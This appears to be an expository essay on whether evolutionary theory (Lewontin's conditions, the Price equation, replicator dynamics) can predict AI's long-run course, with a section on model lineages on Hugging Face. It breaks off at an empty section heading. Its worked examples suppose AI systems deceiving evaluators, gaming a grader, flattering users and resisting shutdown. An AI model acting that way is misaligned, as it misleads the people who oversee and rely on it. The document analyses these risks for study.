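# Whether evolutionary models can predict long-run outcomes for artificial intelligence and human societies

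## What an evolutionary model predicts

An evolutionary model describes a population whose members differ, leave different numbers of successors and pass on some of their traits. It predicts how the population's makeup changes over time. Biologists built such models for genes and organisms. Other researchers have since applied them to languages, firms and institutions, and lately to artificial intelligence, where the population might consist of AI models, the programs around them or the written instructions that steer them. Some of these researchers think evolutionary theory shows where AI and humanity will end up, while others doubt that it can.

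The dispute matters in practice because AI development already contains loops of variation, testing and copying. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists several systems in which AI proposes changes to a program, tests them and builds on the ones that work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents do this to their own code. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect that current trends may soon produce evolvable AI, meaning systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a statement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller argued from biology that such systems would be "particularly hard to control". If selection pushes AI towards a harmful trait, developers would want to know while the trait is still rare, but nobody should base policy on such forecasts unless evolutionary reasoning can support them.

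The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, had read *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and in June 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He compared the slow development of plants and animals with the rapid development of machines, from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern. He argued that machines are selected by their usefulness to people, much as living things are by natural selection. Clocks, for example, might go extinct if watches replaced them. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, at least until they developed reproductive organs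 of their own. He called the outcome a question of time, and ended by proposing that people destroy every machine at once, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant this.

Butler's letter is vague about inheritance. A few years later, in about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, addressed it in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club, which Taylor and Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself. The copies vary slightly by accident, and the ones that best suit their surroundings find fuel most easily and run longest. Marshall concluded that natural selection would then be in full operation.

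### The conditions for selection

Marshall's sketch already has the parts that the geneticist Richard Lewontin later turned into a standard list. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Differences in fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents. (In the 1970 wording the resemblance concerns fitness itself. Lewontin's later versions ask only that the trait in question be heritable.)

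He wrote that a population will evolve while these conditions hold. They are very general and leave the mechanism of inheritance open, so cultural transmission counts as well as genes. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Here "natural selection" covers both, so a company that copies its best-selling model and retires the others is selecting in this sense.

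Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves successors. It does not measure quality or value to anyone. It depends on how soon a variant reproduces as well as on how many offspring it has. Godfrey-Smith shows this with two types of cell that each split in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every cell has two offspring, but the first type multiplies by 2 per day and the second by only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the first takes over.

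Conditions this general leave open how faithful the copying is, how large the steps between parent and offspring are, and whether anyone with foresight is doing the choosing. Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine?* in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will therefore make them selfish. They grant that AI development can meet the conditions, but argue that this settles little about which traits will spread.

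Strictly, the three conditions don't even guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a toy population of twelve individuals differ in wealth. The wealthier ones have more offspring, and wealthy parents tend to have wealthy offspring (the heritability is 0.74, where 1 would mean that differences between parents reappear in full among their offspring). But offspring also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel exactly, so the next generation has the same spread of wealth as the last.

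### How small advantages compound

Where offspring do match their parents, small advantages grow large, because each generation's gain multiplies the one before. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and grows 10% faster than the rest in every generation. The ratio of the variant to everything else starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so after $t$ generations the variant's share is

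$$p_t = \frac{1.1^t}{1.1^t + 99}.$$

The share grows slowly at first, reaching 2.6% after ten generations and 6.4% after twenty. It passes half in generation 49 and 99% in generation 97. The general rule, called the replicator equation, is that a variant's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population's average.

If the advantage ends after twenty generations, perhaps because rivals have copied its source, the variant's share stays near 6% from then on. An observer who measured it during those twenty generations would have seen the same numbers whether or not the advantage was going to last. A lower starting share also delays the variant's spread. With the same 10% edge, a variant that begins at one in a million needs 145 generations to pass half. Lo and Zhao prove for their own model that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour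 is rare enough at the start.

Real advantages can be much larger than 10%, and they can depend entirely on the surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. An hour of growth at those rates would multiply the ratio of mutant to ordinary molecules by about 42,000. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

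### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The compounding example assumed perfect copying. George Price, an American working in London, published an equation in the early 1970s that drops this assumption. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from little more than a record of which descendants came from which ancestors. In words, the change in a trait's average has two parts. Selection contributes one part, because parents with some values of the trait leave more offspring than parents with others. Transmission contributes the rest, because offspring may differ systematically from their parents. In symbols,

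$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is an individual's value for the trait, $w$ is its fitness, and a bar marks a population average. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average of $w\,\Delta z$ over all parents, so parents with many offspring count for more.

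In an imaginary population of AI systems, half deceive the people who evaluate them and half are honest. Let $z$ be 1 for a deceptive system and 0 for an honest one, so that the average of $z$ is the deceptive share. Deceptive systems have fitness 1.2 and honest ones 1.0, for an average of 1.1. The covariance between fitness and $z$ is $0.6 - 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.1 gives 0.045, so selection raises the deceptive share from 50% to 54.5%.

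Next suppose that developers retrain each new generation, and that this turns 10% of the offspring of deceptive systems honest. Selection is as strong as before, but $\Delta z$ is now $-0.1$ for deceptive parents, so the transmission part is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times (-0.1) / 1.1$, or about $-0.055$. This outweighs the gain from selection, and the share of deceptive systems falls to 49.1%. A forecast based only on selection would have wrongly predicted a rise.

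If the same fitnesses and the same retraining apply in every generation, the deceptive share falls only until it reaches 40%, where selection and retraining balance, so deception persists. If the population starts at 1% deceptive under the same rules, the share rises towards 40%. Deception dies out from any starting point only if retraining converts more than one in six of the deceptive offspring.

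The 40% figure depends on the numbers staying constant, an assumption that the Price equation doesn't contain. The equation is an identity that holds for any population with ancestors and descendants, whatever happens to it, so it is not a forecast. Frank says that in its abstract form it has too little information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. The biologists Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen have dismissed it as a tautology on roughly these grounds. Frank, who had used the word himself, accepts it but thinks the complaint misses the equation's purpose, which is to separate selection from everything else. Forecasting requires further assumptions about fitness and inheritance, and the prediction depends on those assumptions.

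People have often hoped to get a forecast out of a related result, the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The usual reading of it follows if one puts fitness itself in the place of the trait $z$. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and with perfect copying the transmission part vanishes, which leaves

$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} \ge 0.$$

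A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can never fall. In the deception example without retraining, the variance is 0.01 and average fitness rises from 1.100 to 1.109. It rises because deception becomes more common, so "fitter" does not mean "better". With retraining, average fitness falls to 1.098. Harris (2026) gives the same derivation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and stresses that the guarantee fails once mutation is appreciable.

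Fisher himself seems to have meant something narrower. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, split the change in mean fitness $M$ into a part due to natural selection and a part due to changes in the environment, and argued that the theorem concerns the selection part alone:

$$\frac{\partial_{NS} M}{\partial t} = W,$$

where $W$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variance that the separate effects of individual genes account for. "Environment" is a very broad category here. It takes in climate, rival species, crowding and even the changing mix of other genes in the same population. Selection always improves a population's fit to the conditions of an instant ago, but the conditions move, partly because of selection itself. Total mean fitness, on Price's reading, is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". The popular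 picture of evolution as a steady climb therefore gets no help from the theorem that people most often cite for it.

### Three kinds of claim

Butler's letter combines three claims that need quite different support. The first, that machines were improving under human use, described the direction of change at the time. The second, that they would depend on people until they could reproduce by themselves, was a conditional prediction. The third, that they would one day rule the earth, was about an end state, the condition in which a population settles, if it settles at all. Writers on AI and evolution still switch between these kinds of claim without distinguishing them, often within a paragraph.

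To show which way selection is currently pushing a trait, someone has to record which systems have the trait, how many successors each leaves and how the successors compare with their parents. Frank explains that the Price equation can be used in reverse, to work out fitnesses from the two populations and the lines of descent between them. Such measurement is demanding but possible, though it is a weaker guide to the future than one might expect. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, discuss field studies of birds in which larger clutches of eggs typically go with higher fitness and clutch size has considerable heritable variation. By the usual reasoning, clutches should be growing, but apparently they aren't. One explanation is that clutch size depends on how much territory a bird can hold. Selection favours more aggressive birds, but as the whole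 population becomes more aggressive, each bird must fight harder for the same territory, which cancels the gain in clutch size.

Conditional predictions need a derivation or, better, an experiment that sets up the condition and includes a control. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They used twenty AI agents running the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. Every round, the agents tackled an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. One market fined them for wrong answers. Another didn't fine errors but charged for each token, or fragment of text, they produced, so working out the answer cost money. Agents that went bankrupt dropped out and were replaced by new agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts. Nobody told the agents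 the rules. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy across ten runs rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second.

As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs that rise isn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting step tends to produce more careful prompts by itself, which is a transmission effect in Price's sense. This effect probably accounts for less than half of the gain in the first market, because the rise in the control was about half as large as that gain, and the neutral populations replaced their members faster and so went through more rewriting. Final accuracy in the first market was significantly higher than in the control, so selection also contributed.

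The experiment supports the claim that, under these market rules, agents like these will change in this direction. It does not show how often real markets work like that. Boudry and Friederich make this distinction. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way, but they dispute that commercial competition meets those conditions.

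Predictions of end states need the most support. The 40% in the deception example is an end state, and it depends on the two fitness values and the retraining rate staying fixed and on no third kind of system appearing. A serious claim about where AI will settle would need reasons to think that the relevant pressures will persist for as long as the forecast runs, or a model of how they change as the population does. It would also need an account of which new variants can arise, and it should either hold from different starting points or specify which one is assumed. Short experiments and present trends supply little of this, and Butler didn't have it either. Taylor and Dorin report that in 1865, two years after predicting that machines would eventually be supreme, he wrote to the same newspaper describing them as extensions of the human body that would strengthen humankind and help it evolve.

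## Learning described as selection

Some standard machine learning rules use the same equations that describe a population under selection. Selection needs a population, though, and a neural network in training is a single system that changes over time. Evolutionary predictions might still apply to one AI system while it trains, even if it is never copied. Whether they do depends on what corresponds to variants and to fitness in training.

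### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types, and the $z_i$ individuals of type $i$ multiply at a net rate of $f_i$ each, so that $\dot z_i = f_i z_i$ (a dot marks a rate of change over time). If $Z$ is the size of the whole population, type $i$ has the share $x_i = z_i/Z$. The whole population grows at the average rate $\bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$. The quotient rule of calculus then gives

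$$\dot x_i = \frac{\dot z_i}{Z} - \frac{z_i}{Z}\cdot\frac{\dot Z}{Z} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

This is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced to evolutionary game theory in 1978. The change is also proportional to the type's current share, and the equation has no term for mutation, so a type with no members stays at zero. When generations are separate and each individual of type $i$ leaves $w_i$ successors, the corresponding formula is $x_i' = x_i w_i/\bar w$.

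*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) derives the continuous-time replicator equation from a model of separate generations by shrinking the time between them. It then derives the same equation from a model in which people imitate others with higher payoffs, and from a learning algorithm that involves no births or deaths.

### Hypotheses and actions as variants

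The simplest case of learning with this form is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs when evidence comes in. If $P(H_i)$ is the probability of a hypothesis beforehand and $P(E \mid H_i)$ is its likelihood, meaning how probable it made the evidence $E$, then the revised probability is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}.$$

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed that Bayesian updating is the replicator equation for separate generations, with hypotheses as the types and likelihood as fitness. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three times in four, and then sees it land heads. The likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.75, with an average of 0.625, so the probability that the coin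 is biased rises to $0.5 \times 0.75 / 0.625$, or 60%. In a population split evenly between types that leave 0.5 and 0.75 successors each, the second type's share would also rise to 60%. If the next toss lands tails, the likelihoods change to 0.5 and 0.25, and the probability that the coin is biased falls to 43%. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection, without variation, in a fluctuating environment.

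But Bayes' rule is only a special case of the replicator equation, as Harper points out, because a type's fitness can depend on what the rest of the population is doing, whereas a coin's chance of landing heads doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the coin. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the equation describes proportional growth in general, so many systems follow it without inferring anything. The match with Bayes' rule also holds only for selection in infinite populations without mutation. Mutation can bring back a lost type, but a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Iacovacci credits Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, with showing that selection plus mutation corresponds to a different statistical procedure, which tracks a hidden state that changes between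 observations.

Exponential weights, the learning algorithm that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos examine, revises choices rather than beliefs. A program keeps a score for each available action. After every round it adds the action's payoff $u_i$, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$, and it then chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The probabilities therefore change by the rule

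$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{x_i(t)\,e^{\eta u_i}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\,e^{\eta u_j}},$$

which is the replicator equation for separate generations with $e^{\eta u_i}$ as the fitness of action $i$.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions with a probability of 50% each, payoffs of 1 and 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. The better action has a fitness of $e^{0.1}$, about 1.105, and the other has a fitness of 1. After one step, the better action's probability is $1.105/2.105$, or 52.5%. After ten steps, its advantage has compounded to $e^1$, about 2.718, and its probability is $2.718/3.718$, or 73.1%. After fifty steps, its probability is 99.3%. If it had started at 1%, it would have passed 50% at step 46, much like a biological variant with a 10% advantage per generation.

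In the mathematics, "fitness" is the number by which the rule multiplies a share, so the payoffs here could measure anything. Shalizi remarks that all but one of his main results would carry over to learning rules of this kind that replace likelihood with another loss function (a measure of error), provided the average loss settles down over time.

### Börgers and Sarin's result

The form of exponential weights above requires the payoff of every action in every round, including actions the program didn't take. A reinforcement learner usually finds out only the payoff of the action it took. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that one such learner still follows the replicator equation under certain conditions. Their model is a version of a learning theory that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed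 in the 1950s. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) goes through the proof for a simple case called Cross learning.

The learner picks an action $j$ with its current probability $\pi_j$ and receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of that action by $r(1-\pi_j)$ and lowers the probability of every other action $i$ by $r\pi_i$. So a well-rewarded action becomes more likely and the probabilities still add up to 1. To find the average change for action $i$, one weighs what happens when the learner picks $i$ against what happens when it picks something else:

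$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta\pi_i] = \pi_i r_i(1-\pi_i) - \sum_{j\neq i}\pi_j r_j \pi_i = \pi_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j \pi_j r_j\Big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the expected reward of action $i$, and the sum on the right is the learner's average reward. The result has the form of the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness.

With the same two actions as before and every adjustment multiplied by 0.1, the learner picks the better action half the time and raises its probability from 50% to 55%. The other half of the time it earns nothing and changes nothing, so the average is again 52.5%. Individual learners vary around this average, but the variation disappears in the limit covered by Börgers and Sarin's theorem, where the steps become very small and very numerous. With large steps, early luck can fix a learner on the worse action. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin also analyze cases that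 violate the theorem's conditions. The replicator equation still matters in those cases, but so does "probability matching", the tendency to choose options about as often as they pay off instead of always choosing the best.

The terms of the three fields line up as follows.

| Selection in a population | Bayesian updating | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Hypothesis | Action |
| Share of the population | Prior probability | Probability of choosing the action |
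| Fitness | Likelihood | Reward |
| Average fitness | Overall probability of the evidence | Average reward |
| Share in the next generation | Revised probability | Updated probability |

The replicator equation is useful for forecasting the behaviour of simple learners. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners, with steps scaled down by 0.001, and found that their paths closely matched the equation's predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, both learners ended up defecting, as predicted. They earned 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, the equation predicts that the learners will circle the equilibrium without ever settling on it. These learners were much simpler than a language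 model, and each game had only two players with two actions.

Exploration in learning also corresponds to mutation in evolution. Q-learning, a widely used method that estimates the value of each action, often includes a "temperature" that makes the program try inferior actions some of the time. Bloembergen and colleagues report a 2003 result by Tuyls and others that splits the method's average behaviour into a selection term, which is the replicator equation, and a mutation term, which represents exploration. The two terms balance when the program uses a mixture of actions. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, it ends up choosing the better action 88% of the time. Similarly, a trait that selection favours can stop spreading when transmission works against it.

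Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show a limit to describing learning as selection. Rules that behave alike when steps are tiny can behave very differently when steps are large, and some become chaotic.

### Evolution as a learner

Watson and Szathmáry (2016) reverse the comparison in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, arguing that evolution itself can learn. (Szathmáry is also a co-author of *Evolvable AI*.) They use "learning" roughly as learning theorists do, to mean that small adjustments store information from past experience and direct later behaviour towards good results. Organisms often seem to vary in useful ways, which is puzzling because natural selection has no foresight. Watson and Szathmáry think learning theory can help explain why this happens.

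Part of their answer concerns the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) describes selection as changing the connections between genes in the direction that increases fitness, much as training changes the connections in a neural network in the direction that increases reward. A gene network can come to produce coordinated changes. For example, a mutation that lengthens all of an animal's legs together is more likely to help than one that lengthens a single leg. Past environments therefore influence which variants arise next, as well as which survive. Watson and Szathmáry offer the wider claim as an opinion supported by recent formal results. They hope it will also help explain how ecosystems become organised and how separate individuals merged into larger ones, as cells did in animals.

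If they are right, a forecast that assumes a fixed supply of variation may underestimate how fast a lineage can adapt later. This doesn't imply that the lineage wants anything, since a population's genes can store information about past winters without the genes or the population having beliefs about winter.

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, found a more exact correspondence for species that reproduce sexually. When selection is weak, the standard equations of population genetics become those of a repeated game between genes, in which each gene adjusts its mix of variants by multiplicative weights, a close relative of the exponential rule above. But *Game changing mutation* (2025) points out that Chastain and colleagues didn't show that this process converges or that fitness rises steadily. It adds that the algorithm, though often called "the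 discrete replicator", doesn't approximate the replicator equation in the regime they studied.

Adaptation can also happen without selection. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) describes networks whose connections give way slightly under stress and which are occasionally disturbed. Over time, these networks reorganise in a way equivalent to associative learning, which lets them store several patterns, generalise from them and solve difficult constraint problems. So we cannot conclude that variants competed inside a system just because it has become well adapted or has learned.

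### Gradient descent has no population

Exponential weights and Cross learning work on an explicit list of actions. Engineers train large neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss. It then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a little way downhill:

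$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla L$ for its slope. With a single parameter at $\theta = 1$, a loss of $(\theta-3)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the slope is $-4$ and the parameter moves to 1.4. An evolutionary algorithm on the same problem would make a batch of randomly altered copies, measure the loss of each and breed from the best. Gradient descent instead overwrites the old value with the new one, without trying any alternatives.

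There is still a real family resemblance, and recent formal work has made it more precise. In evolutionary theory, Russell Lande's equation for the average of a trait is

$$\Delta\bar z = G\,\nabla\ln\bar W,$$

where $\nabla\ln\bar W$ is the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness and $G$ is the heritable variation in the population. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls this "literally gradient ascent" and derives several modern training algorithms from evolutionary equations. It also describes an earlier proof that a certain class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent, in a limit, to stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses a random sample of examples at each step. The method builds on Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning and natural selection* (2025), which uses the Price equation to give both processes a common form: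 a force that pushes towards better performance, a metric that rescales the push, and a bias that covers other systematic changes.

Selection and gradient descent differ in $G$, the heritable variance in a trait. If $G$ is 4 and the slope is 0.05, selection moves the average by 0.2 in a generation. If $G$ is zero, the average does not change, however steep the slope. Gradient descent needs no variance, because the program calculates the slope from one set of parameters and an engineer chooses the step size. An equivalence proof can therefore show that the two processes move an average in the same direction without showing that a neural network contains a population.

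This difference also affects the speed of change. *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) compares learners that follow the replicator equation with learners that apply gradient ascent directly to their action probabilities. Both respond to the gap between an action's expected reward and an average, but replicator learners also weight each change by how often they already take the action. By the paper's two-action formulas, with payoffs of 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the better action takes about 46 units of time to rise from 1% to 50% under the replicator equation and about 5 under gradient ascent. Someone who used the replicator equation to predict the behavior of a gradient-ascent learner would therefore expect much more warning of the change than they would get.

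The missing population could be the parameters themselves. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggest that a network starts with a large pool of random weight patterns, and that gradient descent amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. Even on their account, selection happens only once, because the process cannot generate fresh variation on top of what the network has learned, and training on a new task tends to damage the old knowledge. Calling this selection also stretches the word, since a weight can change in size or sign during training but does not reproduce.

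It is sometimes tempting to locate the whole difference in the fact that a trainer chooses the loss. That can't be right, since a dog breeder also chooses what to breed for, and breeding is selection. The choice of loss matters for another reason. In a breeding population, whatever the breeder wants, a dog contributes to the future only by leaving puppies, so survival and reproduction always count for something. In gradient descent the loss may reward correct translations and nothing else, and the trainer may replace it tomorrow. Whether the system itself persists need not enter into it. (Developers do also train several models and keep the best one, which is a selection process between models, separate from what happens inside each training run.)

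### Pope's objection to the human precedent

Another argument from evolution relies more on history than on equations. Natural selection shaped human brains over millions of years, and those brains then learned and invented far faster than genes could change. Some AI safety researchers expect that gradient descent will similarly produce an inner learner that suddenly starts to advance faster than the training process. They call this a "sharp left turn", a leap in capability that alignment efforts fail to keep up with.

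Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had causes specific to biological evolution. The animals of each generation go through many billions of steps of learning during their lives. What they learned is lost when they die, while selection slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, some of what they learned began to accumulate across generations, and the gain was enormous. A neural network in training already keeps what it learns, because each step of gradient descent builds on the parameters left by the last one. So in Pope's view AI has no comparable store of lost learning to recover. Pope has also argued that optimisation with access to a system's internals, as in gradient descent, gives better control than optimisation from outside, even if the person using it has no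 idea how the system works.

In the best reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that Pope has explained the human leap. But he argues that explaining one episode doesn't make evolution useless as evidence, or even as an illustration. By that standard, people would have to discard nearly every historical comparison, because the mechanisms always differ somewhat. A commenter on the essay defends Pope with Pope's own example of an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc, that uses landmines as hubcaps. The commenter argues that if EVO-Inc does this for reasons no other car maker shares, its record is not useful evidence about other car makers.

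Pope seems right that the speed of the human leap is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, because an estimate based on it depends on how much learning was going to waste. But his biology is open to question, because many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, for example, and beavers inherit dams. If such channels are useful enough to have evolved repeatedly, it is a little surprising that such a large gain was left for humans alone. His contrast between animals and AI also fits training better than it fits AI agents in use. A language model can work something out during a long task and lose it when the task ends, unless someone saves it in notes or in later training data. This resembles the waste of learning that Pope describes in animals.

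Mowshowitz's side can still make a more modest claim, that an optimising process can produce a learner whose aims differ from the criterion that shaped it. Selection for reproductive success produced people who use contraception, which shows that this is possible. Estimating how likely it is under gradient descent would require evidence from trained networks.

### What the shared equation supports

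The equation is most useful for predicting which behaviours training will make more common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers deceive the grader and score 1, while its honest answers score 0.9 on average. Under exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1, deceptive answers would become the majority after about 460 steps. If the model never gave a deceptive answer, this rule could not reinforce deception. A developer worried that training will teach deception would therefore need to measure how often deceptive answers occur and how much better they score.

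The replicator equation only approximates how a neural network learns. It treats each action as a separate type, but a network's behaviours share parameters, so rewarding one can strengthen or weaken others. For example, a network rewarded for flattering one kind of user may start to flatter everyone. The equation can't predict how far a learned behaviour will generalise unless that information comes from another source.

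The replicator equation doesn't support claims that a trained system will want to survive. In the coin example, the probability that the coin was biased rose from 50% to 60%, and nobody would conclude that this hypothesis wanted to persist. An action that becomes more likely under exponential weights persists in the same sense. Harper regards even Fisher's theorem as a mathematical fact that happens to fit evolutionary processes, rather than a fact about natural selection itself. The same is true of the replicator equation, so a learning algorithm can follow it without having other features of living things, such as the fear of death.

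A trained system could still come to protect itself. An agent that plays a video game will learn to keep its character alive if the designer's scoring gives it points for every second the character survives. Safety researchers also argue that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. That argument may well be right, but it assumes that the agent has long-term goals and can foresee being switched off, and neither assumption follows from the replicator equation.

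## Whether AI models form a reproducing population

Gradient descent changes one network at a time, but developers also copy networks, alter the copies and abandon many of the results. Over time, this gives models ancestors and descendants, which makes them more like a biological population than anything inside a single training run. How close the resemblance is depends on what counts as the unit that reproduces.

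### Five candidates for the unit

The most obvious candidate for the unit that reproduces is a network's weights, the file that stores its parameters. Another is a fine-tuned variant, which a developer makes by training an existing model further on new data. A company's training recipe (its methods, code and choice of data) also passes from one model to the next, as do prompts and agent programs, the code that gives a model tools and organises its work.

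| Unit | What passes to the copy | Fidelity | Source of variation | One generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file | Exact, apart from rare hardware errors | Almost none | One copy |
| Fine-tuned variant | The parent's weights, as a starting point | Exact until the new training begins | New data and goals | One round of fine-tuning |
| Training recipe | Methods, code and data | Loose, since engineers revise and reinvent | Any part of the process | One model trained from scratch |
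| Agent program | Source code | Exact until someone edits it | Edits by people or by the agent | One edited version |
| Prompt | Text | Exact, or roughly the same after a rewrite | Wording | One rewrite |

Which AI model counts as the fittest can depend on whether every download counts as offspring or only modified versions do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that in 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, was one that detects sexually explicit images. The model with the most modified versions was the image generator FLUX.1-dev.

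A million identical copies of a model don't meet Lewontin's conditions, because they don't vary. Boudry and Friederich say the same of most computer viruses. Fine-tuned variants, agent programs and prompts do vary, and computers copy altered versions as exactly as the originals, so the changes last.

Training recipes are harder to classify. The largest changes in AI are changes to these recipes, but a new flagship model usually starts from random weights instead of its predecessor's parameters. It inherits only some code, some data and the engineers' opinions. The claim that AI lineages pass on their traits is therefore much better supported for a chain of fine-tuned models than for a company's successive flagships.

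### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face and drew family trees using the links that developers had logged between models. One of the smaller trees starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen children. Five were fine-tuned variants, and the others were quantised versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

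To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, a short record of details such as its licence, task and supported languages, as its DNA. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models paired at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If every child changed 10% of its traits at random, it would share 90% with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling, because both siblings would have changed. Siblings can resemble each other more than their parent only if they tend to change in the same way. For example, if 60% of children switched to the same new licence, a child would match its parent 40% of the time and a sibling 52% of the time.

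The way models are tagged may explain part of this result. A fine-tuned model has a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. But Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern in the model cards, the longer documents that describe each model.

Individual traits changed often and mostly in one direction. Across 320,065 links between parent and child models, the licence changed in 14.98% of cases, usually from a restrictive or commercial licence to a more permissive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. The task changed in 23% of cases. Children listed fewer languages than their parents and tended towards listing only English. Their model cards were about half as long, and around 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text.

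Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. That may be right, but changes between parent and offspring count as transmission in the Price equation, not selection. It would be evidence of selection if models with permissive licences left more descendants than models with restrictive ones. Researchers could test this because the data include the number of children each model has.

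The study also measures labels rather than behaviour. At a 15% rate of change, only about half of a model's great-great-grandchildren would still have its licence, assuming that changes are independent and never reversed. But a developer can change a licence by editing one line, without changing the model's weights. The metadata doesn't show whether a tendency to flatter or deceive users survives four rounds of fine-tuning.

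### Traits that pass through training data

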